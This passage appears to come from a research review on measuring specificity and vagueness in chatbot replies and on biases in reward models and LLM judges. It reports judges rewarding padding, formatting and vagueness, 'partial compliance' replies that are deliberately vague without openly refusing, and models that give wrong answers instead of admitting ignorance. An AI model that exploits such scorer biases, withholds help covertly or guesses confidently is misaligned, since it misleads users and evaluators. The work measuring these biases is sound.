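where $N$ is the number of replies in the collection and $f$ is how often this one appears. The second uses the same formula for each word, with $f$ as the number of replies that contain it, and takes the value of the rarest word. The researchers used each measure to train a chatbot with an adjustable specificity setting from 0 to 1.

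The setting based on whole replies had almost no effect. One stock reply, "Must support! Cheer!", answered 1,216 different posts, but many equally general replies appeared only a few times because people worded them differently. PMI handles such replies better. An unusual wording of "That's nice" is unlikely after any message, so its probability given the message and its overall probability are both low, and their ratio stays close to 1.

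The setting based on the rarest word did work. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the share of replies that human raters called informative from 14% to 42%, but also increased the share they called irrelevant or ungrammatical from 39% to 43%. The middle setting produced the replies most like those people had written, which suggests that real conversations mix general and specific replies.

Ko, Durrett and Li (2019), in *Linguistically-Informed Specificity and Semantic Plausibility for Dialogue Generation*, found that rarity is only one part of specificity. They trained a chatbot with three measures: how rare the reply's rarest word was, how unpredictable its words were on average, and a separate model's estimate of how much detail it contained. When they removed each measure in turn, removing the estimate of detail lowered ratings of informativeness by 0.20 points out of 5. Removing the rarest-word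 measure lowered them by only 0.08, a drop that could be due to chance.

Forcing the chatbot to be specific also made more of its replies implausible. In small talk, raters found 65% of its replies plausible, compared with 87% for an ordinary chatbot. When the researchers read 200 replies themselves, they judged about a third implausible. One was "i am not sure if i can afford a babysitter, i am a millionaire." Newer chatbots rarely contradict themselves so obviously.

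The specific replies also got lower ratings for staying on topic, 2.92 compared with 3.16 for a version without the specificity measures. Ko and colleagues say this is because people are more likely to judge generic replies as on topic. But when they used classifiers to choose more plausible replies, the on-topic rating rose to 3.45, although the replies scored almost as high as before on an automatic measure of specificity. The raters may therefore have disliked the nonsense more than the specificity.

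### Truth, usefulness and tone

Neither these measures nor a swap test shows whether a reply is true. A popular but mistaken explanation for purple seedlings could have a higher PMI than an accurate but unusual one.

These measures also do not capture usefulness, since a reply that copies the user's message can score higher than a real answer. They do not capture tone either, so "Only a fool would leave tomato seedlings on a cold windowsill" could score as well as a kind reply with the same diagnosis.

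## Checking automatic judges and reward models for a preference for vagueness

If an LLM judge or reward model favours vague replies, vague chatbots will get higher win rates than they deserve. An evaluator can test for this by giving the model specific and vague versions of the same replies and counting how often it rates the vague one higher. The evaluator can also keep the replies the same and change the user's message. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect how well a reply answers the message.

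### Two versions of the same reply

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preference models on matched pairs of replies that differ mainly in vagueness. Ordinary replies from a vague chatbot and a specific one make a poor test because they also differ in accuracy, length and tone. To create each pair, GPT-4o first answered a question normally. It then rewrote its answer as a high-level overview that mentioned many related aspects without much detail on any. Finally, it rewrote the overview to be precise, going deeper into the most relevant aspect and keeping the length about the same. The preference models compared the two rewrites and never saw the original answer.

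The second rewrite is necessary because a language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. GPT-4o might tidy the grammar or add a closing summary, whatever the instruction. If the evaluator compared the original answer with the vague rewrite, a judge that favors tidy grammar would seem to favor vagueness. With two rewrites, both versions are tidied in the same way. But this only cancels changes that happen in every rewrite. If GPT-4o adds headings when it makes an answer vaguer and removes them when it makes the answer precise, the two versions will still differ in format.

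For question $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the vague version's score minus the specific version's, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most human raters chose the vague version and 0 otherwise. The study reports two figures for $N$ questions:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

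The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$ is 1 when the model scores the vague version higher and 0 otherwise. Skew is therefore how often the model chooses the vague version, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

Suppose people choose the vague version in 20 of 100 pairs, and a reward model chooses it in 60, including 15 of those 20. The model's skew is 60%. Its choices differ from people's on 50 pairs, 45 where only the model chose the vague version and 5 where only people did, so its miscalibration is 50%. Skew alone is not enough, because a model that chose the vague version in 20 entirely different pairs would have the same skew as people but differ from them on 40 of the 100 pairs.

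Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions about research on language technology. People had written 78 of them for an earlier dataset, and the team generated the other 22. The team chose scientific questions because these need detailed answers, so preferring the vague version would clearly be a fault.

### How often the models chose the vague version

Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, chose the vague version about 61% of the time on average. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

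A skew of 61% is a mild preference. With 100 questions, its standard error is about 4.9 points, so it is only 2.2 standard errors above an even split. Testing four models adds less certainty than it seems to, because they judged the same pairs and were all trained on the same Skywork preference data. The disagreement with people is more worrying, because the reward models predicted which version people would choose no better than a coin toss, which would disagree with the human majority half the time on average.

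The study's three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also chose the vague version more often than people did. Their choices differed most from people's on vagueness and length.

The human verdicts on vagueness are more open to bias than those on the other features. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for length, list formatting, jargon and excessive agreement, but the vagueness pairs required knowledge of the field, so three of the researchers judged them. They knew what the study was testing and could probably tell which version was meant to be vague. Their agreement score was 85.7%, the highest for any feature. The score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so only about 57% of their verdicts were unanimous. Any bias in their verdicts would affect the miscalibration figure but not the 61%, which doesn't depend on human judgement.

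### Breadth and lists

The 61% is also hard to interpret because the vague versions differed from the specific ones in more than vagueness. GPT-4o was told to cover a wider range of topics as well as to give less detail. One published pair answers the question "How has clarification question generation been studied in the NLP [natural language processing] community?" The specific version is continuous prose that mentions particular models, such as BERT. The vague version is organized under headings such as "Data Utilization," "Diverse Applications" and "Prospective Trajectories." These would suit almost any topic in the field, so this version would do badly in a swap test against other research questions. But the question asks for a survey, and a judge could reasonably prefer the answer that covers more topics.

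The list format could matter even more. In the study's separate test of formatting, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. Suppose a third of the vague versions were lists, their specific counterparts were prose, and the models chose the list in 89.5% of those pairs. The models would then need to choose the vague version in only 47% of the remaining pairs to reach 61% overall, which would show no preference for vagueness in those pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't report how many of the vague versions were lists, so this is only a possibility.

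The training data fits this explanation fairly well. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork examples, when only one of the two replies was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the researchers' own verdicts, so there is no sign that the people who made the choices in the training data liked vagueness more than the researchers did. This counts against the simplest form of the idea that scorers such as ADEM learn from human ratings to prefer vague replies.

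An evaluator could separate the effects of vagueness and list formatting by making four versions of each answer: specific prose, a specific list, vague prose and a vague list. Comparing the two prose versions would show the effect of vagueness with formatting held constant.

### Retraining on vague rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the preference. They took Skywork pairs in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected reply vague, and trained the reward models to score the human-chosen reply above the vague version.

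Training on 1,000 such pairs reduced the skew by 29.8 points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2), to about 31%, and miscalibration by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. Training on 500 pairs each for vagueness, length and jargon helped somewhat less with vagueness. The skew fell to 38.5%, miscalibration fell by 17.9 points, and the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

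Both intervals for the first remedy are far from zero, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o wrote the vague replies for both training and testing, using the same instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise that kind of overview, which would not help them with other kinds of vague replies. Testing them on vague replies written by people or another model would show whether this is the case.

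Retraining can also overcorrect. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and after they were trained against lists, their miscalibration on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, an increase small enough to be chance. An evaluator should therefore find out how often people choose the vague version before correcting a model, because the aim is to match people's choices, not to eliminate the skew.

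### Judges that like concrete detail

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference that seems to point the other way, a "concreteness bias," or tendency to trust replies with specific details such as numbers, technical terms and citations of authorities. The paper's 80 test items cover this and five other biases. Each item pairs a correct reply with an incorrect one, and in the concreteness items the incorrect reply has the more impressive details. Except in the items about length, neither reply is more than twice as long as the other. Across the six biases, many of the judges tested, including both commercial models and models trained specifically for judging, often chose the incorrect reply.

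These results can be consistent with a preference for vagueness, because the two tests measure different things. A judge fails a concreteness item if it misses an error or gives it too little weight. In the vagueness pairs, neither version is meant to contain errors. A judge that rewarded whatever looked thorough could fail both tests, choosing numbers and citations in the concreteness test and many headings in the vagueness test. An evaluator could check for this by adding a third version of each answer, as detailed as the specific one but with false details. A good judge would rank the accurate, specific version first and would not rank the false one above the vague one.

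There may be a more direct connection, because all four reward models in the vagueness study were probably trained on the OffsetBias data, which is part of the Skywork collection. For some of that data, Park and colleagues had a weaker model answer an instruction and GPT-4o answer a similar but different one, then marked GPT-4o's answer as worse. They note that GPT-4o's answer tends to be more concrete but off-topic. Training on such pairs could lead a reward model to penalize off-topic answers or to penalize detail. Nobody appears to have tested this by training a reward model without those examples.

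Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested padding separately from completeness. In 50 pairs, one answer was an elaborated version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. An ideal judge would call these pairs ties. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these 25 pairs, but they disagreed about padding. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The last column gives the share in which it preferred an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, minus the share in which it preferred the same content without it.

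| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, so it's weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred padded ones. Padded answers differ from vague ones because they still contain every detail of the original, so the formatting results are more useful here. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown could explain much of any preference it had for vague answers with headings, while GPT-4o's could explain very little. Bharadwaj and colleagues average the results from their LLM judges, so they don't show whether GPT-4o favored the vague versions less than the other judges did.

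No one appears to have published a matched-pair test of vagueness on judges newer than the three in that study. Recent audits mostly look for other biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), for example, tested seven LLM judges with an existing catalogue of biases that includes length, position and overlooked errors, but not vagueness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong reward models and judges remained highly susceptible to several biases. The nearest evidence on newer judges comes from *Style over Substance*, which compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash with human judges on conversations among several people. Agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.11 to 0.17). The models could detect extreme changes of topic but otherwise responded mainly to style. The study didn't test for a preference for polished but vague replies, but its results make one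 plausible in newer judges, at least for this kind of conversation.

### Does the score depend on the message?

A reward model can do well in training without using the user's message. Both replies in a training pair are usually on topic, so the message does little to distinguish them. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dataset in which the longer reply wins 80% of the time, so a model could predict that share of the choices by counting words.

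They describe the problem with a causal diagram. The message and the two replies together determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one reply meets the user's need. The replies alone determine "artifacts" such as length, bold type and stock phrases. The contextual signal influences the human choice, and the question is whether the artifacts do too. Ordinary training data may not settle this, because if the more useful replies also tend to be longer, a model that rewards usefulness and one that rewards length will fit the same choices.

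Their remedy, RRM (short for robust reward model), adds training pairs with replies taken from other messages, and labels them by three rules:

- If both replies belong to the message, keep the human choice.
- If only one belongs to it, that reply wins.
- If neither belongs to it, the result is a tie.

Each training example has one message and two replies. Combining an example with two others gives six replies, which form 15 possible pairs for the original message. One is the original pair, eight match one of the message's own replies with a reply from the other examples, and six contain only replies from the other examples and count as ties.

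Suppose the numbered plan about light, water and gradual adjustment was written for a drooping fern, and the training process moves it to the gardener with purple tomato seedlings. These rules call it a tie with the Federer reply, although the plan makes sense there and the Federer reply does not. The plan loses to the reply written for the gardener, even if that reply is just as vague. A human rater would reject some of these labels, but they teach the reward model not to give a reply credit for being a passable answer to any prompt.

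The rules are less helpful when people chose a vague reply over a specific one written for the same message, because the first rule keeps that choice. A model could then learn to prefer vague replies only when both replies are on topic, and still satisfy the other two rules. The approach also assumes that the losing reply in the original pair was acceptable. Most replies from randomly chosen messages will be easy to reject because they are obviously off-topic, just as random conversations make a swap test too easy. The off-topic examples in OffsetBias are harder because they answer a similar instruction.

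### Splitting a score into two parts

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how changing the user's message affects a reward model's scores. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a chatbot with a reward model based on human choices.) They took pairs of replies that QRM-Llama3-8B, an existing reward model, had seen in training, and replaced the original message with random others. The difference between the two replies' scores stayed centred on its original value, so it depended mostly on the replies themselves rather than on what the user had asked.

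They split the score difference $\Delta r(x)$ between two replies to message $x$ into two parts. The prompt-free part, $\Delta r_{\text{free}}$, is the preference the model would have if it didn't know the message, and the prompt-related part is whatever the message adds. They define the prompt-free part as the value that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

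Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over messages, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a score difference into a probability of winning. Once the prompt-free part is removed, the model should on average give the two replies equal probabilities of winning.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a reward model scores the numbered plan 0.6 higher than "Probably the cold soil" for the gardener, and 3.0 higher for the owner of the drooping fern. If the two messages count equally, the prompt-free part is 1.8, since

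$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(0.6-1.8) + \sigma(3.0-1.8)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.23 + 0.77) = 0.5$$

For the gardener, the prompt-related part is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2, which favours the diagnosis by 1.2 points. The prompt-free part, which is the model's general preference for the plan, is 1.8 points, so the model still gives the plan a 65% chance of winning. With more than two messages, a computer finds the prompt-free part by trying values until the average is one half.

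Mao and colleagues give more weight to messages that were likely to produce both replies. This suits their purpose, but it makes the split less useful for detecting vagueness. Hardly anyone would answer the fern's owner with "Probably the cold soil," so the gardener's message might get 90% of the weight. The prompt-free part would then be only about 0.8, and the prompt-related part would shrink from −1.2 to about −0.2. The reward model's preference would seem to depend little on the message, when in fact it changes a great deal from one plant to the other. An evaluator looking for vagueness should weight the messages equally, as in a swap test.

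A simpler version of the check compares the scores of the same two replies across different messages, without any decomposition. A reward model that takes the message into account should score the diagnosis higher for the gardener and the plan higher for most other plant problems, where the diagnosis is usually wrong. If it scores the plan higher by the same margin for every message, its preference doesn't depend on what the user asked.

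Mao and colleagues use the split to train a reward model first on pairs with a small prompt-free difference, putting the others back for later. They tested this on a dataset where 80% of the winning replies were longer. A small reward model averaged 55.8% on RewardBench with this method and 50.6% with ordinary training.

Some newer reward models do respond to the message. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a later model from the Skywork series, on pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, such as the user's race or gender. Identical replies scored systematically higher under the white and male versions. The reward model also gave each reply a bonus under the prompt it had been written for, so the size of the gap depended on which version that was. This bonus favoured tailored content, which would count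 against vague replies, but here it was a fault because the chatbot should have given both users the same answer.

### Recovering the message from the reply

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a program to predict a numerical representation of the message from the reply. This resembles the test in which a judge guesses the conversation, except that the judge chooses from a list.

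They started with 20,000 messages that already had a reply and collected three more replies to each from different language models. Another tool turned each reply into a list of features, $u$, and kept only the 192 strongest. A decoder then learned to predict the message's representation, $x$, from those features. Its error for a reply is

$$\text{error} = \lVert Lu + b - x \rVert^2$$

where $L$ and $b$ are the numbers it learns. A low error means that the reply contains a lot of information about the message. Training on four replies to each message encourages the decoder to rely on what the replies have in common, which is mostly their subject, and to ignore the style of any one writer.

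For the test, Lu and colleagues took 300 pairs of chosen and rejected replies, 100 each about general helpfulness, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each chosen reply to make it either longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the restyled version 87.7% of the time, but lower for the chosen reply than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time.

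The 87.7% shows that the decoder can detect restyling, but none of the rewrites was deliberately vague. GPT-4o-mini rewrote only one side of each pair, so the decoder may have responded partly to side effects of rewriting. The double rewriting in the vagueness study would remove some of that doubt.

The 48.7% is compatible with people caring whether a reply addresses their message, because both replies in each pair were written for the same message. A maths problem can be equally easy to identify from a correct solution and an incorrect one. In safety comparisons, the better reply may be a refusal that says little about the harmful request, while the worse one answers it in detail. People might also prefer specific replies for some messages and general replies for others, and these preferences could cancel out in the overall figure.

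Only the 100 helpfulness pairs come from ordinary human preference data. The maths labels depend on whether the answers are correct, and the safety labels on whether the replies handle the request properly. On the helpfulness pairs the figure was 53%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so people probably did not strongly favour either the more or the less informative reply, as the decoder measures it, but they may have moderately favoured one or the other. Across 70,000 training pairs, chosen replies had slightly lower errors than rejected ones, which suggests at most a weak preference for replies more closely tied to the message.

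Lu and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that the decoder's error contains information that human choices do not, so it can help train reward models. They changed the training so that a reward model learned more from pairs in which the chosen reply also had the lower error. In one test, they lengthened chosen replies in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. An ordinary reward model chose the on-topic version exactly 50% of the time, and theirs chose it 64.2% of the time. Their model was also more accurate on RewardBench (86.8% compared with 83.2%), but it did slightly worse on safety, where good refusals can look off-topic.

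### Other ways to correct a scorer

Most of these remedies require training a reward model again. *BiasReducer* (2026) changes only the last step of an existing one. Many reward models turn the message and reply into a list of numbers $h$ and calculate the score as

$$r = w^{\top}h + b$$

BiasReducer changes only the weights $w$. It targets features such as length, confidence and excessive agreement. A developer might be able to add vagueness, but this can work only if the numbers in $h$ already differ between vague and specific replies.

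An evaluator who uses a commercial LLM judge usually can't change its weights, but can change its instructions. When Soumik told judges to reason step by step before choosing, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. No instruction reduced the preference for padding in every judge, so telling a judge to ignore vagueness may not work either. The evaluator can check by running the matched pairs again with the new instructions.

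### From the scorer to the chatbot

A developer can use a reward model to choose among candidate replies or to train the chatbot. In either case, the chatbot's output can reflect the reward model's preferences.

Suppose half of a chatbot's candidate replies are vague. The developer draws two at random and keeps the one the reward model scores higher. When only one is vague, it gets the higher score 61% of the time. Both replies are vague in 25% of draws and only one is vague in 50%, so the share of vague replies among those kept is 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.61, or 55.5%, which is only 5.5 percentage points more than before this round of selection.

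Training can have a much larger effect. A common method, which Liu and colleagues describe, rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. A number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If vague replies always score $\Delta$ higher than specific ones, the best possible result of this training multiplies the odds of a vague reply by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

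A 61% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.45. With $\beta = 1$, a chatbot that started out vague half the time would end up vague 61% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would give about 90 vague replies for every specific one.

In real reward models, the advantage of a vague reply varies from question to question. If a reward model scored the vague version much higher on 61 questions out of 100 and the specific version much higher on the other 39, even very thorough training would make the chatbot vague on only about 61% of them. To predict how vague a chatbot will become, a developer therefore needs to know how the preference varies across questions as well as its average.

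Experiments show that changing a reward model changes the chatbot that learns from it. Liu and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with RRM. On AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a chatbot's replies with those of a fixed opponent, the first had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.5% and the second 52.5%. Mao and colleagues got 30.5% with an ordinary reward model and 40.6% with theirs. Using Lu and colleagues' reward model to pick the best of eight replies raised the similarly adjusted win rate only from 48.3% to 49.9%, but the chosen replies were about 3% shorter. None of these experiments measured whether the replies became less vague. AlpacaEval also uses an LLM judge, which could itself prefer vague replies.

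Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with any of their reward models. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Blenderbot, trained to score highly on a learned metric, sometimes learned to give the same reply every time. This shows that a flawed scorer can produce an extremely vague chatbot, but not that the milder preference in newer reward models has a noticeable effect.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities that language models assign to a correct but general completion of a text and a specific but incorrect one. Smaller models favoured the general completion, while larger ones favoured the specific one. A large model could therefore start out inclined to be too specific, and a reward model's preference for vagueness would have to overcome that inclination before the chatbot became vague.

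A direct test would be to train two copies of one chatbot, one with the original reward model and one with a version retrained to disfavor vague replies. The evaluator would then run a swap test on both copies' replies, using other messages on the same topics. If the first copy's replies were clearly less specific to the messages they answered than the second's, the original reward model's preference for vagueness would be the likely cause. No one appears to have published this experiment.

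## Recognising when a general reply is the right one

An evaluator who measures vagueness can easily go too far and count every general reply as a fault. Even people gave specific replies only 69% to 75% of the time in the Meena evaluation. A general reply can be right when a chatbot is showing that it is listening, asking what the user means, admitting that it doesn't know, or withholding details that could do harm. Specificity labels and swap tests don't account for these reasons.

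### Showing that one is listening

People give general responses all the time when they listen to a story. Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, call a response generic if it would suit a wide variety of stories, as a nod or "mhm" would. A specific response, such as wincing at an injury or supplying the speaker's next phrase, fits only the moment in the story when it is given.

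They filmed pairs of strangers while one told the other about a close call, such as a skiing accident. In one experiment, with 39 pairs, most listeners followed the story, and some of them also had to be ready to summarise or retell it. The rest worked out how many days remained until Christmas while the speaker talked. In another, with 24 pairs, half the listeners followed the story and half counted words beginning with "t", which made them listen closely without following the meaning.

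| Listener's task | Generic responses per minute | Specific responses per minute | Share generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the story (39 pairs) | 13.3 | 3.8 | 78% |
| Counting days (39 pairs) | 6.1 | 0.3 | 95% |
| Following the story (24 pairs) | 8.9 | 2.2 | 80% |
| Counting words (24 pairs) | 7.1 | 0.1 | 99% |

About four fifths of attentive listeners' responses were generic, so a generic response is no sign of inattention. Listeners who were counting gave almost nothing else. A single "mhm" therefore reveals little, but a whole conversation of them may mean that the listener isn't following. (Counting seems to have affected specific responses more than generic ones, but this difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.)

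Speakers also told their stories less well when listeners were counting. In the larger experiment, raters scored the storytelling 2.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for speakers with attentive listeners, although the plots were equally promising. In the smaller one, speakers didn't know what their listeners were doing, but their endings still averaged 2.25 faults out of a possible 3, compared with 0.40. One speaker, a logger, described how a falling tree had clipped his foot, and his listener gave only a slight nod and a smile. The logger faltered, said "I don't know how exciting that is," and went on to explain why it had been dangerous.

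The lack of specific responses may have caused these problems, but Bavelas and colleagues couldn't test this, because a badly told story also gives the listener less to respond to. They warn against concluding that specific responses are better, since generic and specific responses do different jobs. In *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development*, Tolins and Fox Tree (2014) found that storytellers tend to move on to new events after a generic response and to expand on earlier ones after a specific response. A user who wants to get through a long story may therefore prefer "Go on" to a comment on every detail.

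Specific responses also came later in the stories on average, probably because listeners first need to know what is happening. Evaluators should likewise expect more general replies near the start of a conversation. But they shouldn't expect four fifths of a chatbot's replies to be generic, because each reply takes a whole turn, unlike a listener's nod while the speaker is talking.

### Making a chatbot more specific

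*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested how specific people want a chatbot to be. It compared 28 versions of a small-talk chatbot that differed in how specific and repetitive they were, how often they asked questions, and how closely their replies related to the user's last message. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and then rated the conversation on eight qualities, mostly from 1 to 4.

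They changed specificity partly by making rare words more or less likely. When a user said they were studying law, the unadjusted chatbot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With rare words made moderately more likely, it added, "How long have you been studying?" A larger increase produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test," and the largest produced gibberish.

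People enjoyed the conversation most when the chatbot's words were about as rare as those in human conversations. They found this version more interesting and a better listener than one whose word rarity wasn't adjusted, but also less fluent and less sensible. They gave low enjoyment ratings to both the most generic and the most specific versions.

The best setting depended on what the researchers asked. In a separate test, crowdworkers read two conversations and chose the more interesting chatbot. They chose the version that people had enjoyed most over the unadjusted one 75.5% of the time, and an even more specific version over the unadjusted one 84.1% of the time. A developer who asked only which chatbot was more interesting would therefore have chosen a more specific version than the one people enjoyed most.

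Crowdworkers may also forgive a generic reply more readily than an odd one. After reading 100 examples, See and colleagues thought that one relatedness setting made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers rated that version a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers tolerated slight nonsense less than they themselves did, and tolerated generic replies that ignored the user more. In a blog post about the study, See suspected that paid crowdworkers might not be good judges of whether a conversation is engaging.

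This chatbot, like the one that Ko and colleagues forced to be specific, was a small neural network that easily became incoherent. Current chatbots can add detail and stay fluent, so the main risk now is that the detail is false.

### Asking what the user means

In *Between and Within*, Goodwin (1986) follows the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff in treating "uh huh" as a "continuer." A listener who says it shows that they know the speaker hasn't finished, and passes up the chance to speak at greater length or to question what the speaker has said. A chatbot that says "Go on" therefore implies that it has understood everything so far. If it hasn't, it should ask a question instead.

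A clarifying question can be too vague. Suppose a user writes, "It keeps crashing. How do I fix it?" The reply "Could you tell me more?" leaves the user to work out what is missing. "Which program is it, and what error message do you see?" is slightly longer but much more likely to get a useful answer. An annotator should accept the decision to ask, but can mark down the vaguer question.

See and colleagues found that people tolerated many questions from a chatbot. Crowdworkers enjoyed the conversation most when 65.7% of the chatbot's replies contained a question, and thought it listened best at 48.9%. The people in the original conversations asked questions in only 28.8% of their replies. When the chatbot asked a question in nearly every reply, only 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many. But the task was to get to know each other, and the researchers didn't separate clarifying questions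 from social ones. Someone who needs help with a broken program may be less patient with questions.

### Leaving out detail on purpose

A chatbot may also give only general information because the details could help someone do harm. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this "partial compliance" and compare it with a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers related information, and a full answer.

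In the study, 480 people in the United States were asked to imagine having a harmless or a harmful motive for each request. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book or to offend people. Each participant rated eight replies, or 3,840 in total, on qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction.

People liked full answers best. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. The imagined motive made almost no difference overall.

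These ratings can't show whether a general reply was the right one, because people preferred full answers even when they imagined a harmful motive. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague" and never openly refuses. Such replies may have done well partly because people didn't notice the refusal. A user with a good reason for asking might think the chatbot had nothing more to offer. It would be more honest to give the general answer and say that it leaves out the details, but the study didn't test this. The closest option, a refusal that offered related information, got lower ratings.

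Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, then scored the same kinds of reply. They often ranked partial compliance below all three kinds of open refusal, and several ranked flat refusal first when the motive was harmful. When a harmless-looking request came with a harmless motive, most reward models favoured full and partial compliance. The models therefore disagreed with users most clearly when the motive was harmful.

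This can be true even though Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose the vague version of an answer 61% of the time. Their pairs compared a vague answer with a specific one, whereas here the alternative is often a refusal. A reward model could overrate vague answers to ordinary questions and still underrate general answers to risky ones. A developer who retrains a reward model against vagueness should therefore include some risky requests in the tests. Otherwise, the retrained model could push a chatbot from safe general information towards flat refusals or dangerous detail.

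### Admitting ignorance instead of guessing

Rewarding detail is also risky when a chatbot doesn't know the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have said they didn't know. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

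Another model grades the answers. One question is about the energy content of a kind of coke, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. A request for more context also counts as not attempted, which is reasonable here because the questions are meant to be complete, but would be unfair in ordinary conversation, where users often leave out details.

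If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it adds 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results come from a newer version of the test, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

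The table compares four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results. Some entries, including the shares of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate, are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores using the formulas above.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
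|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

If an evaluator counted right and wrong answers together, as a specificity score might if nobody checked the facts, Fable 5.1 would get 90%, Opus 5.5 about 83%, Carbon 63% and Argon 50%. The net score puts Carbon first and Fable 5.1 level with Argon, because Fable 5.1 gives as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones.

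SSA, the average of sensibleness and specificity, has the same problem, because an undetected error scores a full point and an honest "I don't know" only half. If 20% of guesses are right and raters catch half of the wrong ones, guesses average 0.6 points. When an evaluator checks every fact and subtracts a point for each error, as in the net score, the same guesses average $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing then scores higher than "I don't know" only if more than half of the guesses are right.

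Penalising errors without rewarding knowledge would be just as misleading. A bot that always said "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score would also be 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, but far behind the leaders now. Evaluators therefore need to report specificity and accuracy together. They also need to separate honest uncertainty from padding. Artificial Analysis does this in a test of communication style that lists "filler and generic language" separately from truthfulness and acknowledging uncertainty.

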